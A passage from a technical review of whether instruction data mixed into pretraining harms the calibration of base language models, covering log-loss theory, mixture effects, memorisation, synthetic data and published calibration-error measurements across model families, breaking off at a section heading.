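Accuracy rose over the same period, from 78.5 to 82.6 percent on MMLU and from 51.6 to 66.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. If Base were worse calibrated than TrueBase, any of these changes could be responsible. If the two were equally well calibrated, that would be mildly reassuring about the changes as a whole, although a harmful change and a helpful one could have cancelled each other out.

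Even the difference in instruction data is uncertain. The card for Base lists its instruction data as "None", but Sirovatka and colleagues report that the long-document stage, with about 117 billion tokens, included FLAN and other instruction-style data on mathematics and code. They do not report what share of the tokens this data made up. Base was trained on instruction data if it went through that stage, but the card is inconsistent about whether it did. The card's introduction says it did, and the card gives an extended context length, but its list of limitations says Base had no long-document training.

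TrueBase was probably trained on many question-and-answer pairs. Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens came from a pool of 20 trillion, which included over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the data supplier generated. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rewritten web pages, and one of the rewriting methods turned pages into question-and-answer pairs. Sirovatka and colleagues say that all phases of pretraining used the same mixture, apart from a growing weight on mathematics and code, so TrueBase's data should have included these pairs. Arcee's claim that TrueBase contains no instruction data makes sense if the term means demonstrations of how an assistant should respond, but not if it covers any question followed by an answer.

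### No calibration figures for the matched models

Nobody appears to have published calibration measurements for two base checkpoints that differ only in whether they saw instruction data. Li et al. and Sirovatka et al. report benchmark accuracy for their base models but no calibration metric. No later paper is known to have measured calibration on the Index or Trinity checkpoints, though one may have been missed.

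Li and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers. They could have calculated a calibration error from the same test run, since it requires little more than those probabilities and the answer key. Their purpose was to show how much instruction data inflates benchmark scores, and accuracy was enough for that.

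## What does theory predict when instruction data is added to pretraining?

Theory gives no general reason to expect instruction data to damage calibration, though there are no calibration measurements on matched checkpoints to test this. Developers normally train on instruction data with the same log loss as on web text, and log loss favours calibrated probabilities on the text a model trains on. However, researchers may test calibration on something else. Instruction data could also make a model overconfident if the model memorises the answers or if the answers vary too little.

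### Why miscalibration costs log loss

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 on a large set of questions, and 60 percent of those answers are right. Counting only whether the chosen answer is right, its average log loss is

−(0.6 · ln 0.7 + 0.4 · ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model gave these answers a probability of 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.673. This improvement requires no new knowledge, because the model only has to assign 0.6 wherever it now assigns 0.7. Further training should produce such a simple change.

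Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved an exact version of this argument for predictions with two outcomes. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its stated probabilities would lower its expected loss. This follows because log loss is a proper scoring rule. If events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70 percent of the time, no other number would give a lower loss. If they happen 60 percent of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss.

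This condition is a form of local optimality, and a model can meet it while its loss is far above the minimum. For example, a model that always predicts each token's overall frequency cannot lower its loss by relabelling its probabilities.

Minimising log loss does not make every kind of model calibrated, though. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which converts a number x into a probability along an S-shaped curve. In their example, the true probability is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is higher. The curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated because no S-curve can follow these steps. Deep networks can represent many more corrections, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained ones to be calibrated. They only conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, finds those corrections.

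Real models are at best approximately optimal. For log loss with two outcomes, Błasiok and colleagues proved that

2 · smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 4 · smCE

Here the gap is how much the best smooth adjustment of the logits would reduce the loss, and smCE is a calibration error related to smooth ECE. Because smCE is squared in the bound, a model can be noticeably miscalibrated even when the gap is small. For example, a gap of 0.005 allows an smCE of up to 0.05.

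### From single predictions to whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to language models. Take any rule that sorts responses into classes, such as answers with the same meaning or responses with the same option letter. For each question, let c be the total probability of the most probable class. An adjustment assigns to each level of confidence a number τ between −1 and 1, multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by e^τ, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The new confidence is

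c′ = c · e^τ / (c · e^τ + 1 − c)

If c = 0.7, setting τ to −0.44 lowers the confidence to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's confidence in its top classes is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment would lower its log loss on that set. The result holds for any model and for both answer-letter and semantic calibration.

To conclude that an actual base model meets the condition, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the model has already learned, during pretraining, any easily learned adjustment that would lower its loss. They consider this plausible but have not proved it.

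The theory also requires the adjustment to be easy to learn. To lower the total probability of all answers that mean "Paris", the model has to change its probabilities starting with the first token, so it needs an early estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with such an estimate at every point in its response needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment. They did not prove that training would produce that computation.

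A model can probably make this estimate for short answers, but it may not be able to when it writes out its reasoning first, because the answer then depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Some base models, such as Olmo 3, had written-out reasoning in their mid-training data. If such data led a base model to reason before answering, the theory would no longer predict semantic calibration, even though all the training used log loss.

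### A calibrated whole with miscalibrated parts

The theorem applies to one distribution of questions at a time. For a model to be calibrated on trivia, it has to be locally optimal on trivia, and local optimality on the whole corpus does not ensure this. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, gives every answer a probability of 0.7, and gets 80 percent of the history questions and 60 percent of the chemistry questions right. It is calibrated on the combined set but off by 0.1 in each subject. An adjustment that depends only on the model's confidence cannot lower the combined loss, but one that also depends on the subject can.

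The size of each part also matters. If answer letters made up one token in ten thousand, correcting a confidence of 0.9 on letters that were right 60 percent of the time would lower the log loss over the whole corpus by only 0.00003 per token. Training would therefore exert little pressure to correct it.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) provides the best theoretical support for calibration on separate parts of a corpus. The result covers every group of examples that a small neural network could recognise. If a larger network were miscalibrated on one of these groups, adding the small network to it could shift the predictions for that group and lower the loss. The lowest achievable loss never rises as networks grow and cannot fall below zero, so such additions can lower it by a large amount at only a limited number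 of network sizes. At every other size, a network with nearly the lowest loss for its size must be nearly calibrated on all these groups.

The guarantee is weak for small groups. If the theorem limits the error to γ, the average gap between prediction and outcome in a group that makes up a share m of the data can be as large as γ/m. With γ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05 for a group that makes up a fifth of the data, but for a group that makes up one percent, the limit is 1, which is already the largest gap possible. Instruction data makes up less than one percent of all training tokens in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The theorem also assumes that the network has nearly reached the lowest possible loss for its size, and does not show that stochastic gradient descent produces such a network.

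Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that a base model is nearly optimal on each test set separately. They find this plausible when the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, but would not expect it for the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Yet Anthropic's largest pretrained models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, so a model can be calibrated even where the theory doesn't predict it.

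### The best prediction for a mixture

Adding chat data to a corpus changes which predictions are optimal. After a context x, log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token follows x in the training data. Let λ(x) be the probability that x comes from chat data and not from the web. The optimal probability of the next token t is then

p*(t | x) = (1 − λ(x)) · p_web(t | x) + λ(x) · p_chat(t | x)

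When a web text opens with a question, the next token might begin another question 20 percent of the time, as in a list of exam questions. In chat data, an answer nearly always comes next, so another question might follow only 1 percent of the time. The table shows the optimal prediction for two values of λ and how far each prediction is from the actual frequency in each kind of text.

| λ for the bare question | Optimal prediction | Gap on the mixture | Gap on web text alone | Gap on chat data alone |
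|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1905 | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.1805 |
| 0.6 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.076 |

Both predictions are perfectly calibrated for their own mixture. But on web text alone, the second model would give this token a probability of 0.086 when it occurred 20 percent of the time. It would also give too much probability to other tokens, such as those that begin an answer. Its next-token calibration on web text would be worse than before, even though training had worked as intended.

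A large λ does not require a large share of chat data. If a is the share of chat data in the mixture, Bayes' rule gives

λ / (1 − λ) = a / (1 − a) · p_chat(x) / p_web(x)

If bare questions are 20 times as common in chat data as on the web, a λ of 0.05 corresponds to training data that is about 0.25 percent chat, and a λ of 0.6 to data that is 7 percent chat. Instruction data made up roughly 0.25 percent of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining and mid-training data combined, and 7 percent of the data in the mid-training ablations by Li and colleagues and by Walsh and colleagues.

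The predicted effect therefore depends heavily on whether the finished model reflects the average of all its training data or mainly the mixture it was trained on last. The formula can't be used to decide between these, because it assumes a fixed mixture. Mid-training comes last, so its data should have more influence on the finished model, but the falling learning rate limits how far that data can shift it.

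### Context that reveals the source

The effect shrinks when the context makes the source of the text clear. If the question above follows a paragraph that is 100 times as likely on a web page as in a chat, λ falls from 0.6 to about 0.015, and the optimal prediction rises from 0.086 to 0.197, almost the web frequency. If a chat template's special tokens occur only in chat data, λ rises to 1 after them, and the prediction should match chat data alone. A model that can distinguish the sources can therefore be calibrated on both.

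Nakkiran and colleagues reach the same conclusion for whole answers. A model is calibrated on both parts of a mixture if and only if its loss cannot be lowered by adjustments that also depend on which part a question belongs to. They expect base models to meet this condition when the parts are easy to tell apart.

The format of the instruction data therefore matters. Conversations without a chat template, like those in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, look more like ordinary text, so λ should take intermediate values more often. The largest distortion should occur in short, ambiguous contexts, such as a question with no introduction. Many benchmark prompts look like this but most positions in a long web document do not, so a test on long documents could miss a shift that is obvious on bare questions.

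### Predicting text and being right

Researchers usually check a model's confidence against an answer key, whereas log loss checks it against the training text, including any mistakes in that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists causes of false statements by base models, including errors copied from the training data and test questions that differ from that data.

Instruction data could improve calibration in this respect. Suppose web pages answer a certain kind of question correctly 60 percent of the time, instruction data always answers it correctly, and a model has learned both frequencies. With a λ of 0.05, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.62 but would choose it every time, so it would be underconfident by 0.38. With a λ of 0.6, the probability rises to 0.84, and the underconfidence falls to 0.16.

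The example assumes that the model can learn which answers are correct and that the instruction data contains no errors. If either assumption fails, training with log loss can leave the model overconfident that its answers are correct. There are three arguments that instruction data would cause this overconfidence.

### Repetition and memorised answers

A model that has memorised its training answers gives each of them a probability close to 1 and is right every time, so it is calibrated on its training set. If it is equally confident on new questions but gets only 60 percent right, its expected calibration error (ECE) on them is about 0.4.

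*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) observed this in image classifiers that told cars from trucks. A network trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images stayed calibrated on those images but became overconfident on new ones, and its ECE on new images approached its error rate. When every pass used fresh images, the ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. Across several architectures, the difference in ECE between new and training images was no larger than the difference in error rate.

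Language models fine-tuned repeatedly on the same examples have similar problems. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.204 for a model that had memorised its training data too closely and 0.145 for a normally fine-tuned one. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo 3 7B memorised its fine-tuning examples almost perfectly after 16 passes, whether it had 200 or 3,200. Its loss on held-out examples rose substantially, yet repetition gave better results than using more data.

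That last result weakens a common safeguard, in which developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models partly to this practice. A developer who chooses a mid-training recipe by its benchmark scores could accept one that increases the held-out loss. The increase could also be hard to see in the average. If memorisation raised the held-out loss on instruction data by 0.2 and instruction data made up half a percent of the held-out text, the average would rise by only 0.001.

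The argument is sound, but it applies only to data repeated often enough for the model to memorise. A single pass over varied instruction data should not have this effect.

### Synthetic answers with little variation

Much instruction data comes from other language models, and developers often make those models' answers less varied than their probabilities would imply. Suppose a teacher model is calibrated and gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. If the developer always takes the most probable answer, the training data will contain only A. A student model that minimises log loss on this data will learn to give A a probability of 1. The student will be calibrated as a predictor of the teacher's output, but A will be right only 70 percent of the time.

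This happens because of how the developer selects the answers. If a model trains on random samples from its own unaltered distribution p, the expected change is zero:

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested this argument on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers for two passes. The answers came from top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. With the usual setting of 0.95, the sampler always picks the top token if its probability is at least 0.95. At the start of the experiment, this was true for 73 percent of the tokens.

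The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60 percent over four rounds. On average, the answers kept about 80 percent of their entropy each round, compared with 86 percent when Sumit and colleagues turned off top-p and 94 percent when they trained the model on each answer only once. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat, as the equation predicts, but they tested that combination in only one run.

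They also measured answer-letter calibration on 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model averaged 96 percent confidence but only 57 percent accuracy, so they first corrected its confidence with a fitted temperature. After five rounds of standard training, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The version with flat entropy ended up underconfident by about 7 points. Evidently, a model's confidence in answer letters can change even when the variety of its written answers stays constant.

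So synthetic data with little variation can make a model overconfident without contradicting the theory. The experiment is weak evidence about the size of this effect in pretraining, where the answers usually come from a different and stronger model. A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes, so high confidence in its answers is more often justified. The student may also be unable to predict the teacher's answer to an unfamiliar question, in which case lower confidence reduces the student's expected log loss.

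### Answers beyond the model's knowledge

Instruction data often gives correct answers to questions that the model could not have answered. As long as these questions are new to the model, training on them should lower its confidence to match its accuracy, because log loss penalises a model for being confident when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the model can pick the right answer to only 30 percent of such questions. Its average loss would be 1.64 if it gave its choice a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.61 if it gave a probability of 0.3.

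The model may still learn to sound confident, but false answers in a confident tone are not evidence of miscalibration. If every training example answers a question about a birthday with a date, the model will learn to give a date rather than admit ignorance. When it does not know the birthday, it should still spread its probability over many dates, so repeated samples would disagree and its semantic confidence would be low. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated model has to make such errors. For arbitrary facts, its rate of false statements is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

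The experiment by Sumit and colleagues supports this reasoning. When they replaced half of the model's own answers with the correct reference answers, the model became underconfident by 19 percentage points. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) also reports that unfamiliar data helped calibration during fine-tuning, while data that matched what the model already knew made it overconfident. The model learned the familiar material quickly, and its confidence kept growing after its accuracy had stopped improving.

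The worry is justified if the model memorises the unfamiliar answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of unknown facts in a fine-tuning set of fixed size. A higher share lowered performance, most of all when training continued until the model reproduced every example. Stopping early usually gave the best results. The paper measured performance, not calibration, but its results fit the view that overfitting causes most of the harm.

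A model can also be overconfident if its training never tests it on unfamiliar facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies of a fixed group of people. As soon as the models began to learn facts about these people, they made overconfident predictions about people outside the group, though they were less confident about them than about people in the group. Log loss had never penalised these mistakes because no unfamiliar names appeared in training. Web text constantly introduces new names, so pretraining should largely prevent the problem, but adding a narrow set of instructions about well-known facts could bring it back.

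### What the theory rules out and what it leaves open

If a base model is nearly optimal on its training mixture, a simple correction should not noticeably improve its predictions on new text from that mixture. Temperature scaling is such a correction, so the best temperature on this text should be close to 1. A clearly higher value would mean that the model was too confident and therefore not nearly optimal, whether or not the mixture contained instruction data.

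A near-optimal model may still be miscalibrated on web text alone, on bare questions whose source is ambiguous, or on exam questions in a format that was rare in training. It may also become better calibrated about correctness if instruction data replaces unreliable answers with reliable ones. The same model could show several of these effects.

Low log loss also does not prevent the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues observed in long generated texts. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes a correction for this rise that does not increase log loss. Instruction data may change the length of a base model's answers and how much it reasons before answering, so it could affect generated answers even if the model's predictions on human text stayed the same.

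The theory does not predict the size of any of these effects or the direction of the overall change on a particular benchmark. Both depend on how well the model distinguishes its sources, how often it saw each answer, and how the developer generated and filtered the answers.

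## Are current base models still well calibrated?

Recent base models are still well calibrated on most tests researchers have tried, and usually much better calibrated than the assistants built from them. Many of these models have probably seen some instruction data, although their developers rarely say how much. None of the tests compares a model with a version of it trained without instruction data, so the results can rule out a large loss of calibration but not a small one.

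### Answer letters on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU. Each prompt contained one question with four lettered options and no solved examples. They recorded the probability of each letter and sorted the probabilities into ten equal-width bins. They tested the post-trained models with the base model's prompt and with a chat template. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

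| Model | Base | Post-trained, same prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the post-trained models with the chat template, more than three times as high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an increase of 15.8 percent, but they mean percentage points.

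They also write that they scored all four options of each question, but their highest values are too large for that. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. If it had been completely certain of every answer, its ECE would have been 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its first choices alone. The reported value is 0.42, so the table probably gives the calibration error for first choices only.

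The sample also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies they report are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that they used 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, the accuracy in each bin differs from the average confidence by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a first-choice ECE of about 0.04 or 0.05. Five of the six base models are close to that level, and Gemma 3 27B is well above it. Chance could also explain the small difference between the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the same prompt, but not the large differences for Qwen3 4B and the Gemma models.

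The base models rank differently when they judge proposed answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each option in turn and measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to the option being correct. The two Qwen3 models, which had the lowest errors on answer letters, had errors of 0.16 and 0.13 here, while Gemma 3 27B had an error of 0.04.

Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE on P(True), 0.021, but this means little because its judgments hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. One option in four is correct, so a model that always answered 25 percent would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score was 0.188. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099, so it was both well calibrated and informative.

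The base models did badly when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, with errors between 0.17 and 0.52. The post-trained models did worse. If these base models saw instruction data, it did not teach them to state their confidence reliably.

### Three harder benchmarks

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared base and post-trained models on three harder benchmarks. Their prompts included five solved examples for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question; three for BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench; and none for GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows the ECE of seven base models on all three benchmarks and of the post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro.

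| Model | MMLU-Pro, base | MMLU-Pro, post-trained | BBH, base | GPQA, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.024 | 0.642 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 0.533 | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.037 | 0.478 | 0.049 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.059 | 0.191 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.055 | 0.33 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.044 | 0.469 | 0.102 | 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.063 | 0.451 | 0.097 | 0.133 |

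In an eighth model, Gemma 3 1B, post-training raised the calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.07 to 0.66. Excluding Llama, errors on that benchmark ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and from 0.33 to 0.66 for the post-trained models. Accuracy changed little, so the error rose because the models became more confident. On GPQA, for instance, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent after post-training.

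The Qwen2.5 base models were worse calibrated than the others on BBH and GPQA, with average calibration errors more than twice as high. Qwen2.5 3B answered 28 percent of the GPQA questions correctly, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but its error of 0.18 implies an average confidence of about 47 percent. The model was clearly overconfident, and its error was almost as large as that of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro.

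More instruction data in Qwen2.5's pretraining could explain this, but the model families also differ in their other training data, architecture and training schedule. The Qwen2.5 models were only slightly worse than the others on MMLU-Pro, so a general loss of calibration doesn't fit the results well.

Hu and colleagues also averaged the weights of each base model with those of its post-trained version. For Gemma 3 12B, giving the post-trained version a weight of only 10 percent raised the ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.024 to 0.079, and equal weights raised it to 0.265. If instruction data had moved this base model even a tenth of the way towards its post-trained version, its ECE would probably have been noticeably higher. The same reasoning does not work for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE was still only 0.064 when the post-trained version had a weight of 90 percent. Instruction data might also change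 a model's weights in a different direction from post-training.

### Why Gemma 3 27B has two different scores

The base version of Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.103 on MMLU and 0.037 on MMLU-Pro. The post-trained version has a lower ECE on MMLU (0.245) than on MMLU-Pro (0.478). Because the order reverses, no conversion factor could make results from the two tests comparable.

The post-trained scores differ mostly because MMLU-Pro has harder questions. A model that is certain of every answer has a first-choice ECE equal to its error rate. The post-trained Gemma 3 27B was almost certain of nearly every answer on both tests, so its ECE was close to its error rate, which was about 26 percent on MMLU and 52 percent on MMLU-Pro.

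The gap between the two base scores has several possible causes. The MMLU-Pro prompts included five solved examples, which Kadavath and colleagues had found to improve calibration. MMLU-Pro also has about 12,000 questions, so chance should add less than 0.01 to the error, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 in a sample of 285 questions. The number of options and the prompt wording also differed.

Smooth ECE values can also differ because researchers calculate them differently. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the width of the smoothing curve at 0.05, whereas the standard version sets the width from the data. The safest comparisons are therefore between models that the same researchers tested on the same questions, with the same prompts and formula.

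### Sampled answers from many base models

The broadest survey of base models, by Nakkiran and colleagues, measures semantic calibration. In over 650 evaluations, they tested more than two dozen base models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, along with many post-trained ones. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, written-out reasoning followed by an answer.

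Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were usually well calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

The survey also allows a rough comparison between older and newer base models. On OpenMathInstruct-2, Mistral 7B, released in 2023, had calibration errors of about 0.01 to 0.02 when it answered without reasoning. Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2025, had errors of about 0.02 to 0.03. If the newer models saw much more instruction data, that data did little visible harm to their calibration on these problems. A difference of about 0.01 between models from different companies is too small to attribute to any one cause.

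The exception was that base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. Suppose 60 percent of a model's attempts at each problem reach the right answer. The most common answer will then nearly always be right, but the model's confidence in it will be only 0.6, so the calibration error will be about 0.4.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to predict its own answer before it has reasoned. To test this, they trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. When the model reasoned first, the modules predicted poorly and the calibration error was high. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the same problem when it answered in full sentences.

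Nakkiran and colleagues also noticed that some models, especially those in the Qwen family, reasoned even when the prompt asked for only a short answer. In the mathematics tests, they discarded such responses if the first line was longer than about 15 characters. The good results for short mathematics answers therefore cover only cases where the model answered directly. If instruction data had taught a base model to reason without being asked, this filter would have hidden any resulting miscalibration.

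### Checkpoints from the same training run

Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids the differences between model families. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 at four points from 40 to 100 percent of the way through the first stage of pretraining. They also tested the last three of six available checkpoints of Marin 8B, a model from an open research project.

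They tested the models on about 5,000 questions each from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with five solved examples in the prompt. They searched for ten highly probable answers to each question, instead of sampling answers, and added up the probabilities of those with the same meaning. They took the total for the most probable meaning as the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, the average ECE over the checkpoints was 0.07 for Olmo 3 7B and between 0.04 and 0.06 for the other two models. On *Jeopardy!*, it was between 0.02 and 0.03 for all three.

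Wang and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of confidence, produced by add-on modules they trained to rate each answer from 0 to 9. They tested whether modules trained on early checkpoints still worked on later ones. The modules' errors are weak evidence about the model's own probabilities. On *Jeopardy!*, for example, modules trained on early Marin checkpoints had an average error of 0.129 on the later ones, over four times the error of the model's own probabilities.

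Wang and colleagues tested only Olmo 3 checkpoints from the first stage of training, not the finished base model. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data later, in mid-training. The results show that Olmo 3 was fairly well calibrated before it saw most of its instruction data, but not whether it remained so afterwards.

Some of the Marin checkpoints might date from after a change in the training data. Between the first and second of the three tested checkpoints, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 68.4 to 76.1 percent, while total training tokens grew by only about 12 percent. A new data mixture or a falling learning rate could produce such a jump. Wang and colleagues give only each checkpoint's name, token count and accuracy, so it is unclear whether any of them had been trained on instruction data.

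They also report only average errors, which could hide a change between checkpoints. But the averages limit how large the error at any one checkpoint could be. If three errors average less than 0.03, as on *Jeopardy!*, none can exceed 0.09.

Another result suggests that calibration changed little during training. Wang and colleagues fitted a confidence correction on the early checkpoints and applied it to the later ones. This lowered the calibration error of all three models to less than 0.03 on TriviaQA and less than 0.02 on *Jeopardy!*. The correction would not have worked so well if the relation between confidence and accuracy had changed much after the early checkpoints.

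### Long generated text

Good calibration on short answers does not carry over to long generated text. In November 2025, Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models rose above their log loss in such text, which means the models became more uncertain than they should have been.

Small errors can build up in generated text whatever the training data contained, so this isn't evidence that instruction data causes damage. The test could even make a model look better if instruction data made it overconfident. Its entropy would fall, which could offset some of the rise and bring entropy closer to the log loss.

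### How much damage could these tests have missed?

The base models that Hu and colleagues tested had an ECE of at most 0.07 on MMLU-Pro. Because ECE cannot be lower than zero, instruction data cannot have raised it by more than 0.07. Post-training raised it by 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and by at least 0.27 for the others. Any damage from instruction data was therefore smaller than the damage from post-training on this benchmark. Instruction data could have done more damage on GPQA, where Qwen2.5 3B had an ECE of 0.18.

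A low calibration error doesn't show how instruction data affects calibration if the model saw little or none of it. A small absolute increase in error could also be a large relative one. The pretrained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 on its MMLU subset. If Gemma 3 12B would have had the same ECE on MMLU-Pro without instruction data, then the data more than tripled its error, to 0.024.

Solved examples in the prompt could also hide an effect of instruction data. In theory, instruction data should distort predictions most when the source of a prompt is ambiguous. Solved examples remove much of that ambiguity, and most of these tests included them. In Hu and colleagues' results, the three highest base-model errors, between 0.11 and 0.18, all come from Qwen2.5 models on GPQA, the only one of the three benchmarks without examples. That fits the theory, but the GPQA questions were also very difficult,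 and the same three models had errors of about 0.10 on BBH, which included examples.

None of these studies measured next-token calibration on ordinary text. The available figures for it come from older models such as Pythia and Baichuan-2. Instruction data could have made newer base models worse at predicting how a web page continues after a question, and the tests on exam questions and short answers would not have shown it.

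## Does supervised training on instructions damage calibration without reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions often makes a model more overconfident on exam questions, even without reinforcement learning or preference training. The effect ranges from very small in some models to a several-fold increase in expected calibration error (ECE) in others. But in one comparison based on sampled answers, an SFT model's calibration was much closer to that of its base model than to that of the version that also had preference training.

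Experiments on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are the closest available evidence on how instruction data in pretraining affects calibration, because SFT uses the same log loss as mid-training and sometimes the same text. For example, researchers have measured calibration before and after SFT on the Tülu 3 collection, which also supplied conversations for Olmo 3's mid-training. The evidence is indirect because SFT trains only on instruction data, often for several passes.

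### Mistral 7B before and after SFT

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two fine-tuned versions from the Zephyr series, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version had much worse semantic calibration than the other two models. This fits their theory, which covers only training with log loss.

The comparison separates two stages that OpenAI's GPT-4 figure combined, but it covers only one base model and one SFT recipe.

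In their November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that "RL instruction-tuning systematically breaks this calibration". They later broadened the claim in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, to "instruction-tuning procedures systematically break this calibration". Read literally, the new wording includes SFT, but the Mistral comparison does not support that broader claim. Only two of the 35 post-trained models they list are labelled as SFT-only, so their survey is mainly evidence about complete post-training recipes.

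### Fine-tuning LLaMA on two datasets

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally weakens calibration. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open base model from Meta, on two datasets cut to the same size, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which they took about 11,000 single exchanges in English.

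Training ran for three passes. After each pass, expected calibration error (ECE) was measured on predictions of the next token in passages from the Pile, the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text, and the answer letters to MMLU questions.

Training on Alpaca damaged calibration the most, and in almost every run the damage grew with each pass. After one pass over OpenAssistant, however, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions in the prompt. Further passes made its calibration worse. With 128 examples per update, a pass over 11,000 examples takes about 86 updates, so fewer than 300 updates were enough to visibly damage calibration.

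The harm was much smaller with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Additional passes with LoRA often changed the ECE by only about 0.001, and one pass over Alpaca improved calibration on MMLU.

The Pile results matter most for base models because they concern next-token calibration, which the newer SFT studies do not measure. Calibration on the Pile followed the same pattern as on the other two tests, so the harm extended beyond exam questions. However, Zhu and colleagues put "Finish this sentence:" before each passage, which made the test more like a request than a plain document.

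They also continued training the Alpaca model with reinforcement learning and found no significant further harm to calibration. This seems to contradict the DPO result for Mistral, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because they used LoRA for this stage too and started from a model whose calibration SFT had already damaged.

### Overconfidence in newer models

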